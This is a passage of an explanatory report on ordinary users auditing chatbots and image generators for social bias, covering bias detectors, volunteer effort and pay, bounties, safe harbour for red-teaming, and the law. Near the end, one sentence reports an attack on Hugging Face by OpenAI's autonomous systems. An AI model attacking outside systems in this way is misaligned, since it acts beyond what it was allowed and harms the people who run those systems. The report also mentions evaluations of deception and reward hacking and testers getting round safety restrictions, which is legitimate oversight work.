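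The choice of annotators is a more serious limitation for end-user audits. Researchers did all the annotation in *Redirected, Not Removed* and *DyMT-ESB*, and most of it in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*. A detector whose labels match those of AI researchers may still miss what a Hawaiian teacher would notice in an answer about history. An organiser should therefore check a detector against annotations by the people whose knowledge the audit needs.

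### When the agents and the chatbot share a model

In one of the AdaTest++ tasks, GPT-3 wrote tests for a bot that also ran on GPT-3. In HAAC, the chatbot and all four agents ran on Gemini 2.5. If the same model runs both the chatbot and the agent that helps audit it, it may fail to suggest tests for the stereotypes it repeats or to flag them in answers.

Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of biased answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same answers, together they will still miss 30%, so the second doesn't help. Real models fall somewhere in between, because even models from different companies learn from similar text.

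A detector may also favour text from models similar to itself. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) cites work by Panickssery and colleagues showing this preference in AI evaluators. To address it, the paper uses two judges and treats any measure on which they disagree too much as exploratory.

HAAC's detector flagged 89% of turns, but a detector that raises many false alarms about health products can still miss a condescending recommendation to an older shopper. Any such misses would be among the 35 turns it did not flag, and an expert could probably have read them all within an hour.

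Larger audits produce too many unflagged answers to read in full. An organiser can use a detector from a different company and have people read a random sample of the answers it does not flag. The readers should include members of the groups concerned and should not see the detector's result first. If they find bias in 6 of 200 answers, the organiser can estimate that about 3% of the unflagged answers are biased, and has six examples of what the detector misses.

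## Whether people are willing to test, and what it costs them

Reading even a sample of a chatbot's answers, running paired prompts and checking other people's reports all take time. End-user audits depend on how many people will give that time and what they get in return. Kocielnik and colleagues asked eight people who tried BiasTestGPT about this.

### What eight volunteers said

The eight participants had responded to posts on online platforms. All were college students or graduates, and most knew little about language models. The paper lists four in medicine, three in social science, one in psychology and one in liberal arts, which adds up to nine, so it either counts someone twice or contains a mistake. The researchers didn't pay the participants, but the participants could keep using the tool afterwards.

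Each volunteer did two tasks while thinking aloud. In one, they tested a model for a ready-made bias. In the other, they chose a bias of their own, typed in the word lists and had ChatGPT write new test sentences. This took about 40 minutes on average. They then filled in a questionnaire with five-point scales, on which 3 was neutral.

| What the question asked about | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whether developers have the main responsibility for preventing bias | 4.6 |
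| Concern about bias in the AI systems they use | 4.4 |
| Wanting to be able to test those systems | 4.2 |
| Willingness to spend their own time testing | 4.0 |

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people may weigh their concern about bias against the time testing would take. That is plausible, but the gap between 4.6 and 4.0 is only five points in total across eight people, so a few different answers would have closed it.

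The average of 4.0 is also imprecise. Based on the reported t-value, its 95% interval runs from about 3.1 to 4.9, so people like these volunteers might on average be barely willing to give their time, or very keen. The interval accounts only for chance, not for who volunteered. These eight had already shown they would spend 40 unpaid minutes on a bias test, and people who care less about the subject would probably have ignored the post. In a survey reported in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 14.7% of those who answered the open-ended questions thought bias in AI was inevitable and not worth addressing.

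Saying yes on a questionnaire also takes little effort, and the study does not report whether any of the eight participants used the tool again. They said the session had changed how they thought about fairness in AI (4.9) and how they would approach AI systems in future (4.8), but they were answering the people who had built the tool, minutes after using it.

The eight volunteers also rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with an average of about 68. BiasTestGPT scored 74.7, which counts as good, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 90, so the tool could be worse than average. The paper correctly says that the score does not differ significantly from the average. It also reports a p-value below 0.01, which is presumably a slip, since the reported t-value of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.33.

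Some difficulties would matter more to a person working alone, such as the uncertainty over whether a fair model scores 0% or 50%. One volunteer took a higher score to mean more bias, which is wrong below 50%, because a model scoring 20% has a strong association in the opposite direction. Another wondered where the test sentences came from, and a third found the models' names meaningless.

Some volunteers disliked typing stereotypes, especially about groups they did not belong to. They knew they were testing a model, but it still felt like expressing a belief. "I feel uncomfortable to make such a statement," one said. Letting people choose from lists would help, but a tool that offers only ready-made biases loses the main advantage of asking users. BiasTestGPT adds new specifications to a public dataset. A tool that does this should tell people before they type whether anyone could trace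 an entry to them.

### What people did when it was optional

In the WeAudit trial, the 45 students had a ten-minute introduction and then audited the image generator for 40 minutes in class. They took over 12 minutes on average to submit a first report, partly because they were browsing the worked examples. They tried about five sets of prompts for every report. If all 164 reports date from that session, the students spent about 11 minutes on each, on average.

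The students could keep using the discussion forum for the next three weeks if they wished. Seventeen of them (38%) posted 62 comments on 43 reports. This shows some lasting interest in discussing findings rather than in testing. Nine people wrote at least four comments each, and seven of them had submitted only one or two reports. One student, who wrote eight comments and one report, enjoyed the discussion more than the auditing and learned more from it. Counting only reports would miss most of this student's participation.

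Four months later, Deng and colleagues sent a survey to the 37 students who had agreed to further contact. They analysed 17 replies, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 19. Fifteen of the 17 said the session had changed their awareness of how AI can cause harm, and about half (eight or nine people, or about a fifth of the original 45) said they had since looked for bias in AI systems. Some who did not reply may have looked too, but people who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer.

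Looking for bias can also be a modest habit. One student who used image generators for graphic design had become more likely to check the pictures for racial and gender bias. This is useful, but it produces no report that others can act on.

People may lose interest if they test and find nothing, which happened to 35 of the 71 students who tested the shopping chatbot. An organiser can tell them that a test with no failures is still a result, and include it in the totals. Three weeks is too short to show who would keep testing after the novelty wore off.

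### Teenagers as auditors

Several research teams have asked teenagers to audit AI. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues paid 17 teenagers, aged 13 to 17, $10 an hour to attend a two-hour workshop. The participants tried to "break" an image generator, an image search and a search engine's suggestions by getting results they considered wrong or harmful.

At first, 11.4% of the teenagers' inputs concerned identity, such as race, gender or occupation. Many tried political controversies or strange scenes, such as a shark surfing on a sea turtle. After a lesson on bias that took only 15 minutes, the share rose to 48.4%. The lesson had used weddings, secretaries and search suggestions about Asian people as examples, so the teenagers had just seen what sort of thing to try. The study had no comparison group without the lesson, and most participants had some background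 in computing.

The lesson also drew attention away from other problems. The share of inputs that checked facts fell from 16.7% to 4.7%, although the teenagers were good at checking facts when they knew the subject. One who crocheted could see that the stitches in a generated picture were not real. Another tested the phrase "brain rot" because, she said, only people her age used it.

Friends and siblings who sat together laughed at the results and called one another over to look. This enjoyment may do more to keep people testing than an appeal to duty. The teenagers were less sure that their work would have any effect. Most wanted the reports to go to the companies that make the systems, but one expected companies to ignore them because "they just want money".

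*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer project, in which 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 spent 28 hours over two weeks at a science centre. They audited the image model behind TikTok's filters, which alters a photograph according to a written prompt. In the first week, small groups ran about 30 tests each, too few to support firm conclusions. In the second week, they worked together to test whether the model stereotypes occupations, because one participant had noticed that the prompt "basketball player" turned a Black woman into a Black man, while "tennis player" made her white. They ran 1,200 tests, using 25 occupations, four prompts for each and 12 photographs.

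The teenagers also examined how the model changed people's apparent age, which professional audits seldom do. The researchers then analysed the same pictures and reached similar conclusions, though their counts differed slightly from the teenagers'. The judgements were hard for specialists too. When three researchers independently recorded whether the model had lightened or darkened someone's skin, they agreed only about half the time, and they replaced that measure with a simpler one.

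The schedule shows roughly how long a proper test takes. Running the 1,200 tests took two and a half hours, or about 1.75 minutes of one teenager's time per test. At that speed, one person would need about 22 hours to collect the 770 answers that can reveal a gap between 60% and 50% in a chatbot's career advice. Thirty-nine people sharing the work would need about 35 minutes each. Although testing text might take more or less time than testing pictures, these figures suggest that a large test is reasonable to ask of a group but not of one person.

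The researchers supplied the photographs and a shared spreadsheet, combined the teenagers' ideas into one hypothesis, and planned games and snack breaks for each day. The project therefore shows what teenagers can do with good support, but not whether they would start an audit by themselves. What pupils learn may justify the time for a school, even if no company reads the results. *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) describes another two-week workshop, after which all 13 participants could identify possible biases in the examples the researchers showed them.

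### Pay and prizes

When practitioners saw how many prompts people tried for each WeAudit report, they asked how a company could pay for the work fairly. One thought it would be unfair to pay only for reports, because that ignores the time people spend on prompts that don't lead to a report, but also did not want to pay people who only pretended to explore. Output is also a poor guide to value, because many students who wrote few reports relative to the number of prompts they tried produced ones that practitioners singled out as unusually insightful.

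Paying for each report of bias also gives people a reason to submit weak cases, or to keep trying names and topics until a difference appears by chance, because a test that finds no bias earns nothing. Prizes increase this temptation, and most entrants can expect no reward; the Bias-a-thon had four winners among 52 participants. Paying people to complete an agreed set of tests, whatever the outcome, avoids the problem. An hourly rate makes more sense for open-ended searching, where nobody can specify the tests in advance.

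Another practitioner suggested bonuses for examining neglected kinds of harm. The bonuses might correct the focus on race and gender in WeAudit's reports, but they could also attract people to subjects they know little about.

Deng and colleagues argue that the companies that benefit from user auditors' work should pay for it, especially when the auditors come from marginalised communities. Paying them is fair, but it makes them less independent. Someone a company pays to test its chatbot is closer to a contractor than to an outside critic. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by paying into a fund run by a separate organisation, with auditors free to publish what they find.

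### Offensive material and the people it concerns

Much of what researchers know about the psychological harm of testing comes from professional red-teamers, some of whom try to make AI systems produce racist or sexist material. *AURA* (2024) reports that people who do this or similar work had intrusive thoughts and slept worse long after seeing the material. Some also suffered moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values. Red-teamers who were more skilled at making a model produce harmful output could feel worse about doing so.

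*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) explains that red-teaming differs from content moderation because a red-teamer may play a role in a conversation and help create the offensive text, while a moderator reviews what other people have written. The volunteers who disliked typing stereotypes into BiasTestGPT had a mild version of the red-teamer's experience.

These findings may not apply to someone who tests a chatbot for an hour. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) attributes the harm that crowd workers and moderators suffer to repeated exposure, but most end-user audits are short. Many also look for subtle bias, such as a reference letter that praises a deaf supervisor a little less warmly than a hearing one. But the effect probably depends on who is reading. A deaf user may find that letter more upsetting than a hearing user would find a page of insults about strangers. According to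 *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), little empirical research exists on the psychological effects of red-teaming, even among professionals.

The precautions it lists include warning people about sensitive content, encouraging breaks, and letting people choose their topics or withdraw. These are easy enough to adopt without waiting for better evidence. WeAudit asks users to tick a box if the pictures in a report are violent or graphic. A tool could use that tick to hide the pictures until a reader chooses to see them.

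The people who know most about a harm are often those it hurts, so asking for their help adds to their burden. *Grillz on a hijabi* (Solyst, Fong and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day workshop in which five Black Muslim girls aged 14 to 18 used image generators to design fashion collections. They attended for four hours a day, and each received $50. Biased models and faulty safety filters sometimes kept them from making images that reflected their ideas, bodies and cultures. Discussing these failures helped them think critically about AI, which was the workshop's aim, but they had to experience the bias to learn from it.

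The researchers write that the people AI harms are not responsible for fixing it, but they also want those people to help design and assess it. These positions are compatible if taking part is a choice and no one is worse off for refusing. A company that relied on affected users to find its mistakes would not meet the second condition, because users who declined would still be harmed.

Deng and colleagues ran their first trial of WeAudit with university students, partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an unproven tool. The trial therefore provides less evidence of how well WeAudit would serve those communities. An organiser can also save affected people's time by dividing the work. Anyone can send prompts and count answers, but deciding what to test and judging unclear cases may require knowledge that only members of the group have, and they should be paid for this work.

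### Smaller tasks, reporting buttons and warnings

Deng and colleagues suggest splitting an audit into small tasks, so that one person writes prompts, another inspects the results and another checks a report. This would suit the students who preferred commenting and people with only five minutes to spare. But people may lose sight of what the work is for, as crowdworkers often do. Showing everyone the question at the start and the result at the end would help.

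Practitioners repeatedly told Deng and colleagues that reporting should happen inside the AI product. A person who notices a problem could then report it immediately, while the purpose of the request is still clear. Some WeAudit users had found it hard to say whom a picture would harm without knowing where it would be used. Choosing when to invite a report is difficult because people are usually in the middle of something else. A reporting button also catches insults and errors better than it catches unequal treatment, and the company controls both the button and the reports.

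Another design warns people about bias while they write a prompt. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 344 people asked an image generator for a picture of any character. One group received warnings about bias and suggestions for more inclusive wording. For "beautiful girls in the forest", the tool displayed a warning that the phrase defined female beauty by appearance, and it suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead. A second group received advice on adding detail, and a third received no advice.

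People who saw the bias warnings reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than those who received no advice, and more confidence that they could write effective prompts than either of the other groups. But both kinds of advice made the experience more frustrating, so the interruption itself was probably part of the problem. Some participants resented what felt like a reprimand, and the tool flagged even a request for a cute toad. The researchers propose making the warnings more selective and letting users turn them off.

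The warnings require almost no effort from the user, but they do not test the model. Someone who accepts the new wording may get a better picture, while the model remains as biased as before and nobody receives a report. The tool could show pictures from both wordings side by side, so that the user could compare them and have something to report.

### Donated conversations

People can also contribute evidence without running any tests, by donating conversations they have already had. ShareLM is a browser plugin that lets users review their chats with language models and choose which to share with researchers. A transcript alone does not show what the person wanted or whether they got it. MonitrLLM, a free browser extension for ChatGPT, prompts users to report this information.

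After a conversation worth reporting, the user clicks on the extension and fills in five fields:

- what happened in the conversation
- what it was for
- how it went
- a link to the conversation, which ChatGPT creates on request
- a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5

The system uses the link to fetch the full transcript and stores it with the user's answers. Other communities can change the questions, and with a small code change they can collect conversations with a different chatbot.

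*MonitrLLM* reports a trial in which 26 students at an American university used the extension for two weeks. The researchers encouraged them to report at least one conversation a day, good or bad, but set no quota. The students sent 206 reports, about eight each, a little over half of what one a day would have produced. In return, they were entered in a raffle for six $50 gift cards, worth an average of less than $12 per student, or about $1.50 per report. That is a respectable response for so little money, though these were again students who had chosen to join.

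The privacy safeguards are fairly strong. The extension collects only the conversations that users choose to submit. It identifies each user by a random code, so no account is needed, and users can view or delete their reports at any time. The researchers told students not to submit private or sensitive conversations, and anonymised the material before analysing it. But the random code does not remove names or medical details from the conversation itself. The link also lets other people read the conversation, so someone who deletes a report should also disable the link in ChatGPT. Twelve reports were unusable because their links no longer worked, which left 194 from 25 students.

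The students described problems in their comments that their ratings did not reflect. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the 194 conversations (23.1%) had failed in some way. One student gave a 4 to a long exchange, which a thumbs-up button would have recorded as a success, but noted that about a tenth of it was inaccurate.

The researchers identified six kinds of failure, none of which was social bias. The most common was ChatGPT misunderstanding the request, and others included factual errors and long exchanges that never produced a usable answer. The conversations may still have contained bias, because the form did not ask about it and the researchers counted a failure only when the student's rating or comments indicated one. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the 23.1% does not describe all their use of ChatGPT.

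Donated conversations could be more useful as a source of realistic prompts. With the donors' permission, an organiser could remove the personal details from their requests and send each one to the chatbot many times with different names. The donors would spend a minute or two on each report, and a smaller group, preferably paid, would do the testing.

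## What companies and regulators do with users' findings

Users can donate conversations or submit audit reports, but usually only the company that runs a model can fix it, and the company can often ignore a report without giving a reason.

### Inside the company

Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners, providing a rare view of what happens to users' findings inside a company. All worked in the United States, most at large technology companies. Three had no official responsibility for fairness and involved users on their own initiative. The researchers suspect that some people declined to take part because they feared admitting faults in their products.

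Besides help with their own blind spots, some of the practitioners needed users to tell them what fair behaviour would look like, such as how varied a list of recommendations should be. Five wanted evidence from users to help them win arguments with colleagues. One said that users' bad experiences moved business owners far more than a data scientist's graphs did.

The clearest case of a finding that changed a system comes from a team building a model to predict who might donate to a client institution. After talking to past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database favoured wealthy white people, and it changed how it defined the problem and developed its models. The practitioner who described the case was a senior director at a company with at most 50 employees, so the finding had to pass through few people to reach someone who could act on it.

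Elsewhere, practitioners may have to convince many more people of a finding. All 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to show to leaders and colleagues. Developers asked one of them what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad. The practitioner had only "a complex story" to offer, and a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". Perhaps a story gets a manager's attention but practitioners need numbers to get a budget, which would reconcile this with the claim that stories work better than graphs. Users can help with both by reporting the counts from a set of paired prompts and explaining the harm.

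Eight of the 12 said that companies give some users' complaints priority over others. One said that if a group from a major research institute and a single user from a community college both raised concerns, the business team would have to put the institute first. Another said business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's original target audience. A third struggled to get resources for testing language tools with marginalised communities, because data scientists first wanted large-scale evidence of a problem. No such evidence existed, since the company had never considered those communities as users.

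Half of the practitioners doubted that their companies would fully accept user audits, and fear of bad publicity was a major reason. One team had invited users to test its models, and some posted the worst output they could find on social media instead of reporting it. Another practitioner said a user's report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". The fear is understandable, but a user who agrees to report only privately gives up the publicity that seems to have got results in the Apple Card and Twitter cases.

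Deng and colleagues suggest a compromise used in computer security. People who find a security flaw often give the company a fixed period to repair it and publish the details if it does not. A deadline would suit bias reports too, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a repair, because a gap between two groups, unlike a security flaw, can shrink without disappearing.

### Bounties and public testing events

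In 2021, Twitter ran a contest that invited outsiders to look for bias in its picture-cropping algorithm and let them publish the results. Its announcement said it wanted help finding a broader range of problems than it could find alone. Twitter shared the algorithm's code from 30 July to 6 August, and anyone could enter. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021).

Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that Twitter's bounty for finding bias in its image cropping had eight entries on the last evening and about 32 the next morning. More than 10,000 people had posted about the cropping the year before. The gap is unsurprising, because posting a picture takes a minute, while an entry required an assessment built on Twitter's code. Bounties like this are open to everyone but mostly suit specialists, and first prize went to a researcher at a Swiss technical university.

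The entries covered more kinds of bias than the original complaints, which were mainly about race. The winner found that the algorithm favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Others found that it rarely picked out people with white hair or in wheelchairs, and that it preferred English text to Arabic script in memes. Hi-Network also mentions entries about veterans and religious groups. Twitter learned a lot for very little money, about $220 in prizes per entry, and most entrants received nothing.

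The scoring rules probably encouraged this variety, since entrants could earn extra points for considering more than one marginalised community. But the rules gave more points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, objected that this discouraged work on small groups such as trans people, who can suffer some of the worst harms. The organisers themselves disagreed about the winners and added a category of honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low.

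The contest could not have changed the product much, because Twitter had largely stopped using the algorithm in May. Hi-Network reports that a Twitter spokesperson told ZDNet the goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". The company said the findings would inform its thinking about similar problems. When the contest opened, experts told Tech Monitor that a bias bounty needs a commitment to change, and this one had no specific commitment.

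A channel for users' findings that depends on a few executives' approval can close when they leave. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind the contest, hoped to make it a permanent programme, but Twitter laid off most of that team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

Organisers outside the companies have tried to make such events less dependent on one employer. Bias Buccaneers, a project listed by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, involved Microsoft, Twitter, Splunk and Oracle in its first bounty and planned at least two more for 2023. It also arranged to work with AVID, the database that accepted reports from IndieLabel. In August 2023, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that Chowdhury co-founded, helped run a public test of language models from eight companies at the DEF CON hacking conference. More than 2,200 people took part in the test. In late 2024,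 Humane Intelligence worked with a Singapore government agency on an event in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models.

These later events come closer to end-user audits, because typing prompts into a chatbot requires no code. Their effect on the models is hard to trace, because companies update their models often and seldom say which report, if any, led to a change.

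### What a tester risks

Someone who tests a commercial chatbot without an invitation may break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The terms of popular systems generally prohibited users from getting around safety restrictions or producing hateful text, and they made no clear exception for people doing so to expose a fault. A company could close a tester's account without explanation or, in principle, sue.

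Longpre and 22 colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and a company can stop a suspended user from opening a new account with the same credit card or email address. Longpre and colleagues drew partly on their own circle's experience, so their paper does not show how often suspensions happen. They also say that OpenAI, whose models attracted much of the testing, was often lax about enforcement.

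The risk of breaking a provider's rules depends on the test. Asking for two job references, one for a deaf supervisor and one for a hearing supervisor, is an intended use of the chatbot. Trying to make it write racist jokes probably breaks the rules, even if the user aims to report them. Sending several hundred nearly identical requests through the website could also look like forbidden automated use, which is a reason to use the provider's programming interface for large tests.

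Legal action is less likely than a suspension but would be much more serious. Longpre and colleagues point to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and to a section of US copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Researchers petitioned for an exemption from the copyright rule to study bias in generative AI, but US officials refused it in October 2024.

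Several companies already had a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Most of these promises covered only traditional security problems, such as account break-ins. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith, which made their promises much less reassuring. Companies revise these policies often, so the current version is worth reading before a risky test.

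Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits by the company. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts, either through advance approval by a university or other independent body, or through an appeal after a suspension. Testers would have to respect other people's privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

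Advance approval would help researchers more than ordinary users, who rarely belong to a university and may not know they are auditing anything until they notice something odd. An appeal would help these users more. The confidentiality rule would also hinder spontaneous audits, since under it Colin Madland could not have posted the cropped pictures for strangers to test.

In 2025, many of the same researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it might concern. This would be especially useful for social bias, because several companies' models may share a stereotype. At present, a user who finds the same stereotype in three companies' chatbots has to report it three times.

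### The access that specialists get

In autumn 2026, two AI companies gave outside specialists far more access than any user has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, and said METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

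A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes more limited terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

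Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety program falls well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

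Even so, these specialists can see evidence that would answer questions user auditors can only guess at, such as whether a chatbot's reasoning contains a stereotype that its polite answer doesn't show, or whether the company has already tested for the bias and found it.

Social bias does not seem to be a priority for these programmes, so the specialists may not be looking for the harms that users care about. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. OpenAI says the four assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting company's work at Anthropic will include red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. These terms could include bias, but NPR traces Altman's promise to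 alarm over an attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which is a very different concern from social bias.

Users can notice a pattern that specialists with inside access then measure, as happened with Twitter's image cropping. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. A company could do the same for users' reports by publishing each finding, what it decided and why.

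### Where users' evidence counts in law

Users can complain to a national supervisor if a finding gives them grounds to think someone has broken the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 85 gives this right to any person or organisation. The supervisor must take complaints into account but does not have to investigate each one.

The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and most offensive or stereotyped answers are not breaches. The main rules on biased data and human oversight apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and credit. An employer's system that ranks applicants unfairly could fall under them, but a chatbot's stereotyped bedtime story almost certainly would not. The Act originally scheduled these rules to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

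New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools for bias and to publish a summary. The central measure for a tool that selects candidates is

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 47% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.94. The law requires these figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not for disability, so the disability penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler found in hiring models would not appear in a required audit. A user's own paired prompts cannot replace the audit, but a job applicant needs no statistics to complain to the city that an employer has not published one.

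Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, covering important decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. As passed, it left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so individuals could report a problem but not sue under it. In 2025, the legislature delayed the law's start date.

Older discrimination laws do let individuals sue, and the best-known case about AI in hiring relies on them. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability after he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools. A federal judge in California let much of the case continue in 2024, and in May 2025 allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

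Mobley had not run an audit, but his case included a rejection that arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person had read the application. An observation like this can help a case continue, and the court can then order the company to hand over records of how its system treated everyone else. The Apple Card customers did not have such records.

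Europeans can obtain some records without a lawsuit. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum point out that Article 15 of the EU's data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If many people request their data and pool it, an auditor can look for differences between groups. This could help with chatbots that remember their users, but participants have to trust whoever pools their data.

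### Shifted responsibility and outside pressure

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues, who work with the algorithm-auditing Eticas Foundation, object that end-user audits and bounties shift the burden of auditing onto individuals. These people may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and those with the least access to technology are the least likely to take part.

They propose instead that professional auditors work with an established community organisation. The community helps to choose the system, shape the questions and decide what to do with the results. One of their audits examined how an insurance company's software treated people with Down syndrome. The software scanned people's faces to estimate their age, smoking status and body mass index, and set a price for life insurance. A Spanish organisation that had supported people with Down syndrome for years recruited the participants,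 who would have had little reason to trust an unknown auditor.

This addresses the problem of technical skill well and uses people's time better than asking each of them to learn statistics, but it is slower and depends on finding a suitable organisation. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe three cases, which concern insurance, prisons and ride-hailing, not language models. They explain what the communities contributed but report no resulting change to any of the systems.

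Companies may also use audits to claim approval. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that a company which collects reports from its most marginalised users and fixes nothing risks "ethics-washing". Twitter's experience suggests that a public contest is an unreliable way to win praise, since NBC News responded with a headline calling the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. The danger is greater when users report through a private channel, because the company can announce how many people took part and nobody outside can check what they found.

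Company-run audits also limit what users can conclude. Another practitioner observed that developers leading an audit look for mistakes in a product, while users might decide that the product should not exist. For example, a form for describing a repaired output gives users no place to say that no chatbot should rank job applicants.

Deng and colleagues therefore want platforms where user auditors can jointly pressure a company that ignores serious problems. They cite Turkopticon, a site where crowdworkers review the people who hire them. An independent group can share the work of a large test, agree on a deadline for the company and keep its own copy of every prompt and answer. If the company does nothing, the group can publish the evidence or take it to a regulator, a journalist or a lawyer.

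Outside pressure favours loud voices, and practitioners described the same bias inside companies. A group with many followers will get a faster response than a small one with a worse problem, and companies may fix whatever embarrasses them most. Costanza-Chock argues that bounties are only a small step and that companies also need their own teams checking for bias at every stage, along with external auditors and substantial regulation. With those in place, a small group could get a problem fixed without needing many people to share its finding.
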